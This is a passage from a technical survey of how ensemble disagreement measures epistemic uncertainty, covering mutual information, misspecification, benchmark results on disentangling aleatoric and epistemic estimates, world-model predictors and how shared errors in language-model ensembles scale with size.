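h(pₙ) − E[h(pₙ₊ₘ)],

where E averages over the examples that the learner's method of gathering data would really produce. The result depends on the loss, on how the learner updates its predictions and on where the new data come from. It can even be negative, for instance when the early data were misleadingly one-sided. Letting m grow without limit divides the uncertainty into a reducible and an irreducible part, but Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the reduction for a realistic m instead, since nobody has infinite data.

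Alamri and colleagues, who also let the loss determine the measure, regard the debate over axioms as unnecessary for that reason. They add a term that connects the model to reality. For log loss, their total is

KL(p̄‖p) + disagreement + mean member entropy,

where p̄ is the pooled prediction and p the true label probabilities. If the pooled prediction for a coin is 0.5 but it really lands heads nine times in ten, the extra term is 0.511 nats. The members' predictions determine the other two terms, but this one requires outside evidence about the coin.

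A user still has to know which meaning of "epistemic" a paper uses. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists seven schools of thought about the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a learner thinks a coin is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. Its epistemic uncertainty is the greatest possible if the term means disagreement, but almost none if it means the number of models that remain plausible. Others define it by how far an input lies from the training data, so the learner's belief alone doesn't determine the uncertainty.

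The schools also disagree about misspecification. Suppose a coin alternates between two probabilities of heads, but the model class allows only one fixed probability. Some count the resulting error as aleatoric because no amount of data removes it within that class, while others count it as epistemic because a better class would remove it. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) attributes such disputes to what each side counts as knowledge. The roll of a die, for instance, is a standard example of pure chance, but someone could in principle predict it as a physical process. Kirchhof and colleagues ask researchers to define the terms and to state what the estimate is for.

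### Why more of the same data may not help

Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more training data would remove, and measure it by mutual information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that the definition and the measure can contradict each other. The proof uses the hidden-bit problem without the label noise.

Labels are coin tosses for inputs in region A, and equal a bit unknown to the learner for inputs in region B. All the training data come from region A, so the learner predicts 0.5 in region B however many examples it has seen. Someone who knew the bit would predict the label there with certainty. The aleatoric part is therefore zero, and the mutual information between the label and the bit is ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

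All of this uncertainty is epistemic as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence. None of it meets the definition of epistemic uncertainty, because no amount of training data reduces it, although a single label from region B would remove it completely.

The paper therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind can remove and a part that requires data from a different source. Which part is larger depends on the data source, and the score for an input doesn't show which.

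This matters even when the training data includes some examples from region B. Suppose one example in a million comes from there and labels again have 10 per cent noise, so the mutual information starts at 0.368 nats. After 100,000 examples, the learner has probably seen none from region B, and the expected mutual information is still 0.347 nats. After ten million, it is below 0.02 nats by the paper's upper bound. Ordinary data collection works in theory, but it takes millions of examples to do what a handful of well-chosen ones would.

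More data can even increase the mutual information. The paper gives an exact formula for how much an observation Z reduces it:

reduction = I(J; Z | D) − I(J; Z | Y, D),

where J is the hidden cause, Y the label to predict and D the data so far. The first term is what Z reveals about the cause. The second is what Z would still reveal about the cause to someone who already knew the label, and this part of the information is no help in predicting it.

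As an extreme case, let J and Y be two independent fair coin tosses, and let a sensor report only whether they match. Before the report, knowing J doesn't help predict Y, so their mutual information is zero. After the report, knowing J determines Y, and their mutual information is 0.693 nats. The learner's prediction for Y stays at 0.5, so the report doesn't change its total uncertainty about Y, only how much of that uncertainty learning J would remove.

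A smoother example in the paper uses two hypotheses about a random curve. They agree completely between −3 and 3, where all the training data lie, but allow different amplitudes beyond that range. The learner must predict the value at 4. With no data, both hypotheses predict zero on average and differ only in how far from zero the value might be. After the learner sees part of the curve, each hypothesis extends it differently, so their average predictions differ too. In the experiments, the mutual information rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 training points to 0.0145 with 32.

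An obvious objection is that "reducible" was only ever supposed to mean reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. The paper replies that practice often assumes the stronger meaning, for example when researchers validate an estimator by showing that its values fall as the training set grows. That is a fair criticism of such tests, because in the problem with the hidden bit a correct estimate would stay constant. (An ordinary ensemble's disagreement would fall anyway, because training leads every member to the same hedged prediction.)

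The criticism applies less to standard active learning, which requests a label for the high-scoring input itself. Here that input lies in region B, so the learner would request the label it needs. The problem arises when nobody can label such inputs, perhaps because they concern the future, or when a team responds to high scores by collecting more data from its usual source.

### Whether the two estimates are really separate

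Mutual information and mean member entropy can guide different actions only if they do not rise and fall together on almost every input. To test this, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, implemented nineteen methods and evaluated them on thirteen tasks, such as detecting corrupted images and predicting how much human annotators disagree. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over predictions, so the usual formulas can split their uncertainty into two components.

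On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve approaches, including deep ensembles. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of them. Images that scored high on one estimate therefore tended to score high on the other. The paper concludes that none of the approaches separates the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

Some correlation is natural because ambiguous photographs are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet, so a model has less experience with them. Mucsányi and colleagues use the annotators' disagreement as the true aleatoric uncertainty and estimate that such effects account for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also paired an ordinary classifier with a method trained to detect corrupted images, and the two scores had a correlation of only 0.15. A less entangled pair of scores is therefore possible, but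 the low correlation doesn't show that either score measures its intended quantity.

The way the two estimates are calculated also contributes to their correlation. Neither can be negative, and they add up to the entropy of the pooled prediction. If that entropy is 0.056 nats for an easy image, both estimates must be small, whereas both can be large for a hard image. A test set with many easy images and some hard ones will therefore tend to produce a high correlation even if the members are exact posterior samples. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used separate methods for the two estimates, but their rank correlation still reached 0.91 in one of its models.

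A newer benchmark, *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026), measures how strongly the true values of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are correlated. It takes the inputs from 13 real datasets and generates numerical targets for them from known priors, with known noise. This gives a reference posterior and therefore the correct values for both kinds of uncertainty. The benchmark compares 17 methods on 312 tasks.

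The true posterior variance and the true noise had an average rank correlation of 0.42. One likely reason is that noisy labels provide less information, so a learner remains more uncertain where the noise is high. For an ordinary ensemble of networks, the correlation between the estimates of these two quantities was 0.36, slightly lower than between the true values. Wizgall and colleagues therefore consider the entanglement, when measured against posterior variance, less severe than earlier work reported.

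The new benchmark shows that the correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates isn't enough to judge whether an epistemic estimate is right. Across the 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, and the methods with the least entangled estimates were not the most accurate. These results don't overturn the ImageNet findings, because the benchmark used small networks and covered only numerical predictions, for which the variance formulas lack the shared upper limit that entropy imposes.

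Wizgall and colleagues also checked whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a good substitute for this direct comparison. They trained the methods on white wines and used the epistemic estimates to pick out red ones. When the red wines lay far from the training data, the methods that had estimated epistemic uncertainty best were largely the ones that did best. When the red and white wines were equally far from the training data, the ensembles did best, and the two best methods from the direct comparison did little better than chance. A good score on such a task can therefore depend as much on how the inputs are unfamiliar as on how good the estimates are.

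### Reading a ranking and reading a level

If the members are sound, ranking inputs by disagreement ranks them by how much one label for each would teach the learner about its parameters. The top input is therefore a good one to label next if the aim is to learn the parameters. It may be a poor choice if only some parameters matter for the final task, because its label could teach the learner mostly about the others. The ranking doesn't show where mistakes are likely, since an input whose label is known to be a fair coin flip ranks last even though its label is the hardest to predict.

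A user can also treat the level of the divergence as the expected excess loss over many similar inputs, but not as the error on one of them. For example, if 1,000 coins have biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model predicts 0.5 for the first toss of each, the expected log loss is about 0.193 nats per coin higher than if the biases were known. This difference equals the mutual information. For individual coins, the excess loss ranges from zero for a fair coin to 0.693 nats for one with two heads.

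The divergence can be low even when the learner doesn't know the parameters well. For a coin with a bias anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, it is only 0.027 nats, because a single toss is hard to predict whichever value is right. The bias matters much more to someone betting on the total of 1,000 tosses, and the mutual information between the bias and those tosses is about 1.9 nats. The divergence for one label therefore understates the relevant uncertainty when a decision depends on many labels with the same unknown cause.

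Levels from different methods are harder to compare than rankings. In one of Wimmer and colleagues' experiments, classifiers trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones had to classify irregular polygons. The ensemble and the Laplace approximation both became more uncertain, as they should, but the Laplace approximation's total uncertainty was about five times as high, so a threshold tuned on one method would be meaningless for the other. Two sets of exact posterior samples would have given the same value with the same data and prior.

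## Agreement caused by shared model limits, inputs and features

Exact posterior samples disagree when the data are consistent with several answers, but the members of a real ensemble may not. They may all extend the same trend too far beyond the data, ignore the part of the input that matters, or be unable to represent the right answer. They then agree on a wrong answer, and their Jensen-Shannon divergence is low.

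### A pattern that no member can express

The exclusive-or problem is a small example of misspecification. Each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, which are 0 or 1, and the label is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The labels contain no noise. Suppose every ensemble member is a logistic regression, which gives label 1 the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(a + bx₁ + cx₂)]).

Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 adds b to the logit, whatever x₂ is. For exclusive-or, this change must raise the probability of label 1 when x₂ is 0 and lower it when x₂ is 1, so no value of b works for both cases. If the four inputs are equally common, the log loss has a single minimum at a = b = c = 0, where the model gives label 1 a probability of 0.5 for every input. Training therefore ends there from any random seed.

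The members' disagreement is then zero and their entropy is 0.693 nats, so the usual formulas attribute all the uncertainty to label noise. But the labels have no noise, so the excess loss is 0.693 nats on every input.

Varying the training data hardly helps, because with 1,000 examples, models fitted to reweighted data disagree by only about 0.0015 nats. Samples from the posterior disagree by about the same amount, so both methods miss nearly all of the epistemic uncertainty.

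A calibration check doesn't reveal the problem either, because half of the inputs with a predicted probability of 0.5 do have the label 1. A comparison with a richer model would reveal it, because logistic regression with an added x₁x₂ term can bring the loss as close to zero as training allows.

Whether the missing 0.693 nats count as epistemic depends on the definition, as with the coin that alternates between two probabilities of heads. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (Kato et al., 2022) states that most practitioners disregard misspecification. But someone deciding whether to trust the prediction needs a definition that includes misspecification, because the loss is the same under any definition.

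### Bias in models that could express the answer

A neural network with a few hidden units can represent exclusive-or, so choosing a better model removes this kind of error. However, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that ensemble members can share an error even when their model class contains the truth.

The bias-variance decomposition divides a learner's expected loss into label noise, bias and variance. If the same kind of model were trained many times, on different datasets and with different seeds, bias would be the gap between the truth and the average of these models, and variance would be how far the individual models scatter around that average. Ensemble disagreement can reflect only the variance.

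Part of the bias is approximation error, which misspecification causes. The rest is estimation bias, which arises because learning from a finite dataset requires regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, and this pulls every model in the same direction. For example, a model might be able to represent any coin, but be trained by a procedure that adds ten imaginary heads and ten imaginary tails to the data. After ten real tosses of a two-headed coin, it gives heads a probability of 20/30, or 0.667. Members that differ only in their seeds all give this same probability, with an excess loss of 0.405 nats. After 1,000 tosses the probability is 0.990, so more data reduces this error, whereas no amount of data would enable logistic regression to represent exclusive-or.

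Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate estimation bias with a deep ensemble on artificial data. The input x lies between 0 and 1, and the target is sin(1/[5(x + 0.16)³]) plus normal noise with a standard deviation of x². The curve oscillates more than seven times with little noise below x = 0.4, and is smooth but noisy above it.

Each member predicts a mean and a variance. Regularisation prevented the members from fitting the oscillations, and they made similar errors. In that region, the ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was high, although the true noise was close to zero, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low. The aleatoric estimate was high because the variance that best fits the data is the noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. If every member's mean is off by 0.5 in the same direction at a point where the noise variance is 0.0001, each member learns a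 variance of about 0.25, while the variance among the means is zero.

Jiménez and colleagues trained models on 20 freshly generated datasets with ten seeds each. A ten-member ensemble also missed some of the variance in these 200 models' predictions, because its members shared one dataset. Bootstrap ensembles still missed some of it, so the bootstrap estimate that Jain and Bates used as their standard may itself be too low.

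The curve in the one-dimensional example was designed to be hard to learn, so the example doesn't show how large these errors are in practice. But Jiménez and colleagues report the same problems on a real dataset, and the argument about bias doesn't depend on that curve.

They advise users to check for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds. Held-out data reveal a high loss but not always its cause. In the exclusive-or problem, for example, the average loss is the same as for coin tosses. The estimates also aren't guaranteed to be lower bounds, because large initial weights can make an ensemble's variance too high, as in the linear models of *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Still, treating a low estimate as a lower bound is much safer than treating it as proof that epistemic uncertainty is low.

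### Far from the training data

Members can also agree because they all extend the same trend. Suppose two logistic regressions have learned from inputs between −1 and 1 that label 1 becomes more likely as x increases. One has a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 3, so their probabilities for label 1 are 1/(1 + e^−x) and 1/(1 + e^−3x).

| x | Member A | Member B | Entropy of pooled prediction | Disagreement |
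|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.818 | 0.593 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.437 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.998 | 0.229 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.0003 | 0.00002 |

The disagreement peaks just beyond the training data and then falls almost to zero, because both members' probabilities approach 1 even as the difference between their logits grows from 2 at x = 1 to 20 at x = 10. If the label at x = 10 is 0, the pooled prediction has a log loss of 10.7 nats.

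Confidence far from the training data can also be justified. *JUCAL* gives the example of an electronic component that was tested at temperatures from 10 to 120 °C and always failed above 100 °C. It will almost certainly fail at 500 °C too, although that is far outside the tested range. The members should agree here because there is good physical reason to expect the trend to continue. But they would make the same predictions without that reason, so their agreement doesn't show whether their confidence is justified.

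Distance does not always produce agreement. If member B had a weight of −1 instead of 3, the disagreement would rise from 0.111 nats at x = 1 to 0.693 at x = 10. This can happen when the training data don't determine whether the probability rises or falls along some direction. Disagreement then works as a warning, but it fails when the data determine whether the probability rises or falls and leave open how far that trend extends.

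### The general result for ReLU classifiers

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved a related result for neural networks made of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region its logits are a linear function of the input:

f(x) = Vx + a,

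where the matrix V and the vector a are constant within the region. If one feature of the input grows without limit while the others stay fixed, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Every logit then changes at a constant rate. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and each difference now either grows without limit or stays constant, so the probabilities settle at fixed values.

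The theorem extends this to ensembles. As the feature grows, the members' mutual information approaches a fixed value, and so do the entropy of the pooled prediction, the highest pooled probability and the average variance of the label probabilities. The theorem has three conditions:

- Every member is a ReLU classifier.
- A single real-valued feature grows without limit.
- Each member's matrix V for its final region contains no zeros, so every feature affects every logit.

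The fixed value need not be zero. If the growing feature also changes each of a member's logits at a different rate, that member becomes certain of a single label. The disagreement then approaches the entropy of the members' votes, which is zero if they are unanimous. Once the input is far enough away, whether the ensemble flags it depends on whether the members favour different labels, not on how unfamiliar the input is.

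Ulmer and Cinà illustrated the theorem with two classes of points in interlocking half-moons. A single network, dropout and an ordinary ensemble all produced large open areas of constant uncertainty. Small changes in the input affected the uncertainty scores mainly along the boundaries between the predicted classes. For the single network, only about 6 per cent of the plotted points violated the condition on V.

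Two of their results favour mutual information. Unlike the other scores, it was lowest around the training data, as it should be. The areas of constant uncertainty were also less noticeable for an anchored ensemble, where training pulls each member towards a different draw from the prior. Ulmer and Cinà suggest this is because such training makes the members more diverse.

The theorem describes only the limit as a feature's value grows without bound, and some features can't grow that way. Pixel brightness has a maximum, for example, and a categorical feature can't grow at all. The theorem is therefore most relevant to tables of measurements, such as medical records, in which a single value can be extreme because of an error or a rare condition. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether the result also holds for GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use.

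### Unfamiliar images

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, trained an ensemble of five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They tested the ensemble on a mixture of 80 per cent CIFAR-10 images and 20 per cent photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The house numbers were concentrated among the images with high pooled entropy, but many CIFAR-10 images had high pooled entropy too. The epistemic part of the entropy was not systematically higher for the house numbers than for the CIFAR-10 images.

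Aldomà and colleagues use the term "unknown unknowns" for inputs on which every member extrapolates confidently and wrongly. They argue that disagreement measures only the conflict among the hypotheses in an ensemble, so it leaves out uncertainty due to missing hypotheses.

*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports a more favourable result on CIFAR-10, where a deep ensemble's average mutual information was 3.2 times as high on out-of-distribution images as on ordinary ones. Mutual information also detected out-of-distribution images better than the highest predicted probability did.

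The two findings are compatible. Aldomà and colleagues sorted the images by bounds on their entropy before comparing them, whereas the ratio of 3.2 compares overall averages. Average disagreement can be three times higher on unfamiliar images even when most of them go undetected. Suppose disagreement is 0.3 nats on 10 per cent of ordinary images and 30 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and zero on the rest. The averages are then 0.03 and 0.09 nats, but the members agree completely on 70 per cent of the unfamiliar images. A higher average on unfamiliar images therefore shows that disagreement gives some information about unfamiliarity, but low disagreement on a particular image doesn't show that the image is familiar.

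### Inputs that no member uses

Disagreement depends only on the members' predictions, so changing a part of the input that no member uses can't change the disagreement, even if it changes the right answer.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a similar case in a model that robots use for planning. A frozen, pretrained network converts each camera frame into numerical features. A second network, the predictor, uses the robot's actions and the features of the last three frames to predict the features of the next frame. In the simulated task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. The predictor receives the pusher's position and velocity directly, but must infer everything about the block from the image features.

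They trained three predictors from different random starting points on resampled data and measured disagreement as the spread of their predicted features. They trained another small network to estimate the block's position from the features, and measured physical error as the distance between the position estimated from the predicted features and the block's true position in the simulator.

The main experiment used 200 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair had the same starting state and the same actions, but something changed partway through one of them. The predictors predicted only one step ahead and always received the three latest real frames, so their inputs could show the change. The table compares each changed run with the unchanged run in its pair.

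| Change | Physical error multiplied by | Disagreement multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| More friction | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove to the block | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting | 1 (physics unchanged) | 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the block kept sliding after the pusher stopped pushing. The predictors' errors nearly tripled, while their disagreement fell by about a quarter. The harmless lighting change increased disagreement more than any of the physical changes did. The shove could not affect disagreement at first because it wasn't yet visible in the frames. Two steps later, when the displaced block was in view, disagreement was 0.74 times its value in the unchanged runs.

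This signal would not work as an alarm, because it flagged changed runs less often than unchanged ones. At a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of unchanged runs, it flagged 2 per cent of runs with a slippery floor and 3 per cent of runs with a shove.

Khan and Šiljak also checked whether the block's motion could explain these results, since disagreement was generally higher when the block moved further. Motion does explain why disagreement fell in a separate series of tests, where increasing friction made the block move less. On the slippery floor, however, the block moved almost twice as far as before, so motion alone should have raised disagreement. When they compared only steps with similar movement, disagreement on the slippery floor was still 14 to 45 per cent lower.

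### Why the predictors missed the change

The response to the slippery floor may be missing because the frozen features don't contain the evidence or because the predictors don't use it. To test the first explanation, Khan and Šiljak trained a classifier to tell from three frames' features whether the floor had become slippery. It ranked a random slippery example above a random normal one 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for chance, so the features contained at least some of the evidence. The classifier did worse with the change in friction, at 60 per cent, so the features were part of the problem there.

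They then altered the predictors' input directly in 40 runs. One version replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current frame, which removed all visible motion. Another took the earlier frames from a different run. Every version kept the real current frame and actions.

On the slippery floor, the block typically moved 46 pixels across the three frames, more than the thickness of its limbs. Removing this motion raised the members' prediction error by less than 3 per cent and their disagreement by about 5 per cent. Using frames from a different run raised the error by 6 to 65 per cent, depending on the model and the floor, and the disagreement by 24 to 28 per cent. The members evidently used the earlier frames mostly for their content and hardly at all for the block's motion.

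Learning more would have helped the predictors little on the training data. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the action nearly determine what happens next. All the training runs had the same friction. The block's motion mattered for prediction only on a slippery floor, and no training run had one.

This experiment explains why disagreement didn't rise on the slippery floor, but not why it fell by a quarter. If nothing about the change had affected the members' predictions, their disagreement should have stayed the same. Some other difference in their inputs, such as where the block ended up, must have brought their predictions closer together.

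Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble wouldn't solve the problem. This conclusion is convincing if the members differ only in their starting points and all learn to ignore motion. It is less certain if some members have a different architecture or learn from data with varying friction, because a member that used the block's motion could disagree with the rest. Khan and Šiljak haven't tested this, but name a comparison with more diverse members as a next step.

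### Where disagreement did track error

Under familiar conditions, disagreement among the same three predictors was useful for identifying difficult situations. For predictions one step ahead, its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56, and still 0.41 after accounting for how far the block moved. But the correlation fell to 0.22 when the predictors predicted 15 steps ahead using their own predictions as inputs, which is how a planner uses them.

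The study used only three ensemble members, which give a rough measure of spread, although every pair of them led to the same conclusions. The members had only about 5 per cent as much training as the published model, and their errors were more than twice as large. The published model was also insensitive to motion, so short training isn't the cause of that, but better-trained members might have produced different alarm rates.

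The measurement of physical error was also imprecise, because the network that estimates the block's position was typically off by 4.8 pixels, while the typical prediction error in these tests was 7.9 pixels. Correcting for this made the effect of the slippery floor slightly larger, so measurement error is unlikely to have caused it. A more important limitation is that the study covers only one task and one kind of model, and all members use features from the same frozen network.

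*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, August 2026) found a similar contrast between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The audit included five predictors that shared a frozen visual network of the same type and simulated a running animal. The rank correlation between disagreement and the error in the predicted features was 0.678 when the actions came from a trained controller, which kept the animal close to the situations in the training data. With random actions, the correlation was 0.027 (95 per cent interval −0.029 to 0.080). In a further test, it weakened when either the starting situations or the actions became less familiar.

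Disagreement still carried information about error in two other families of models, which Vakalis tested on a mixture of familiar and less familiar situations. Its rank correlations with error were 0.776 and 0.417. Adding a measure of distance from the training data slightly improved the ranking for the first family but made it slightly worse for these two. How quickly disagreement loses its value away from the training data therefore depends on the model, and a correction that works for one may not work for another.

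Both studies measure the spread of predicted features rather than the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which requires probabilities. Their figures can't be converted into nats, but the argument about unused inputs applies to both measures. If a change in the world doesn't alter any member's prediction, it doesn't alter any score computed from those predictions. The divergence could be the less sensitive of the two, because members' raw outputs can move further apart while their probabilities converge, as in the logistic regressions with weights of 1 and 3.

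## Agreement among language models that make the same mistakes

One way to measure disagreement in an ensemble of language models is to compare the probabilities that separately trained models give to the next token. Many users can't see those probabilities, so they compare written answers instead, either from one model asked repeatedly or from several companies' models. These three comparisons measure different things.

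Suppose one model always answers that "kichwa" means "head" and another always answers "tail". Asking the first model twenty times gives "head" twenty times, which suggests no uncertainty. Repeated answers are samples from a single prediction, so their spread estimates that prediction's entropy, which the usual formulas count as aleatoric. More samples only make this estimate more precise. The mutual information between the answer and the parameters depends on how predictions differ between plausible parameter values, so it can't be estimated from one model.

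The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' predictions is 0.693 nats, but this estimates the mutual information only to the extent that the models resemble posterior samples. Models trained from different seeds resemble them roughly. Models from different companies resemble them even less, because they also differ in architecture, data and training. Disagreement between models from different companies can be evidence of ignorance, but it doesn't estimate the mutual information between the answer and any one model's parameters.

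### The part of the loss that averaging recovers

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of their excess loss language models share. They divide the members' average excess loss into two parts:

L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_avg) + (L_avg − E).

Here L̄ is the members' average log loss, L_avg is the log loss of their averaged prediction, and E is the irreducible loss, the lowest that any predictor could reach from the same text. The first part is the spread, which is how much averaging improves on a typical member. They call it visible because it is zero when all members agree. The second part is the excess loss that remains after averaging, which is invisible to the ensemble. The split works for a plain or geometric average, and they mostly use the geometric one.

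For "kichwa", E is zero because the correct answer, "head", is certain:

| Members' probabilities of "head" | Average excess loss | Visible part | Invisible part | Disagreement | Mean member entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.204 | 0.511 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.325 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 | 0 | 0.325 |

In the last two rows, the members agree, so their Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero and doesn't detect any of their excess loss. Their entropy matches that loss in the second row but is far below it in the third.

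Such shortfalls average out if the members are calibrated, meaning that whenever a model makes a particular prediction, the next tokens occur with the probabilities it gave. A calibrated model's average log loss equals its average entropy, so for calibrated members

mean member entropy = E + average excess loss.

The members' entropy therefore already includes all of their excess loss, so all of that loss counts as aleatoric in the usual formulas. These formulas add the Jensen-Shannon divergence to this entropy. When the predictions are close together, the divergence is about as large as the visible part of the excess loss, but the ignorance that all members share adds nothing to it.

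In practice, excess loss can be much larger than disagreement. Eight versions of a 405-million-parameter model from Pythia, an open family of language models, had an average log loss of 0.588 nats per byte of text. A much larger model reached 0.334 on the same text, so the irreducible loss is at most that. The Pythia models' average excess loss is therefore at least 0.254 nats per byte, while their disagreement is about 0.03.

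Calibration seems a reasonable assumption for these models. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues applied a simple correction to the confidence of 45 public models, log loss fell by less than 0.34 per cent. However, this small drop doesn't rule out kinds of miscalibration that the correction can't repair.

### How the two parts change with model size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made their main measurements on web text from August 2026 to reduce overlap with the training data. They compared 72 ensembles of public models and trained their own small models, which predict text one character at a time. The members of each family below differ only in their seeds, except in one family that pairs models of similar size from two generations of Qwen, which also differ in training data and procedure. All spreads include the M/(M − 1) correction for small ensembles.

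As the number of parameters N grows, the visible part shrinks roughly as N^−γ, with γ between 0.08 and 0.20, and the invisible part shrinks roughly as N^−α, with α between 0.17 and 0.33. The table gives the drop in each part that the fitted exponents imply for a tenfold increase in N.

| Family | Parameters | Members | Drop in visible part | Drop in invisible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70–405 million | 8–10 | 37% | 48% |
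| DataDecide, trained on C4 web text | 76 million–1.3 billion | 3 | 31% | 43% |
| DataDecide, trained on the Dolma collection | 191 million–1.3 billion | 3 | 30% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 paired with Qwen3 | 0.5–15 billion | 2 | 24% | 47% |
| Delphi | 0.4–10 billion | 3 | 37% | 53% |
| Character models | 0.9–170 million | 2–3 | 17% | 32% |

The invisible part shrank faster in every family, so the visible share of the excess loss grew. In the DataDecide models trained on C4, this share rose from 5.3 per cent at 7 million parameters to 11.8 per cent at 1.3 billion. In Delphi it rose from 9.3 to 14.4 per cent. Across all the seed ensembles of public models, it was between about 5 and 15 per cent. The Jensen-Shannon divergence had a similar trend to the spread, with exponents between 0.12 and 0.19 in the public families.

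Larger models therefore disagree less and have less epistemic uncertainty, but most of what remains is still shared. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues attribute the uncertainty that disagreement doesn't reveal mainly to the models' limited capacity. Their measurements can't distinguish limited capacity from other shared causes, such as gaps in the common training data or flaws in the training procedure.

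Training the character models on more data hardly changed their spread once they had seen about 25 bytes per parameter. Exact posterior samples would on average agree more as the data grew, which is another reason not to treat seed ensembles as posterior samples. Longer context also had little effect on the spread beyond the first few tokens. On less familiar, specialised text, such as chess games and chemical formulas, the spread was sometimes several times as large as on web text.

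Disagreement fell quickly as model size increased on easy tokens but persisted on hard ones, which may explain why the overall decline is slow.

As the visible share grows, averaging also becomes more competitive with training one larger model. The fitted laws imply that an ensemble eventually has a lower loss than a larger model with the same total budget, but on web text most ensembles still had a higher loss.

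### The unknown irreducible loss

The visible share depends on E, which nobody can measure directly because the true next-token probabilities are unknown. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated E by extrapolating the loss curves of five model families towards unlimited size. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The upper end is DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss on the text, the lowest that any model reached. The measured shares above use this value, which makes them as large as possible.

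Recalculating the share for Delphi with other values of E shows how much depends on this choice:

| Assumed irreducible loss | Visible share, 0.4 billion parameters | Visible share, 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

If the irreducible loss, E, were zero, the visible share would fall as the models grew. In the public families, the trend reverses at an E between 0.14 and 0.20, well below the plausible range, so the rise is probably real. Its speed is much less certain. For models with a trillion parameters, the fits predict shares between 13 and 33 per cent, and varying E widens the range to between 10 and 42 per cent. A formula in which the total excess loss, rather than its invisible part, follows a power law fits the data about equally well, but it can't hold indefinitely because the visible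 share would eventually exceed 100 per cent. The spread and its exponents don't depend on E.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also estimated the excess loss in individual contexts by treating a stronger model's predictions as the truth. At the largest size in each public family, the members' spread explained 27 to 54 per cent of the variation in this estimate, while the entropy of a single member explained 10 to 27 per cent. For the character models, entropy explained more of the variation at every size. This test probably favours the spread, because any mistake that the stronger model shares with the members doesn't count as excess loss.

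### Members that share most of their training

Training several large language models from scratch is expensive, so people often train one model most of the way and then continue training it in several versions. To measure how much diversity this loses, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues branched their character models at four points in training. The two versions at each point started from the same partly trained weights and saw the same remaining data in different orders. The table compares their spread with that of two models trained separately from the start, across six model sizes.

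| Training in common | Spread retained |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90–104% |
| 2.5% | 83–97% |
| 12.5% | 66–72% |
| 62.5% | 25–38% |

If f is the fraction of training that the members share, the fraction of spread lost is roughly

0.857 × f^0.445.

Branching halfway through training loses about 63 per cent of the spread, and branching with a tenth of the training left loses about 82 per cent. The formula isn't exact at the end of training, where it predicts a loss of 86 per cent. The true loss there is 100 per cent, because members that share all their training are identical. The formula is also based on small models, with only one pair at each size and branching point.

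Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a trained model's weights and trains small additions to them, reduced diversity further. Pairs of LoRA versions branched at 62.5 per cent had a quarter to a half of the spread of versions in which all the weights continued to train.

Forcing branched models to disagree doesn't solve the problem. In a further experiment, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded one branch for predicting differently from the other. The spread grew to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its previous size, but the members' average loss rose by 93 to 106 per cent of the added spread. The extra disagreement came almost entirely from worse predictions, and averaging the members did little more than offset the loss the reward had added.

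### Choosing the same wrong answer

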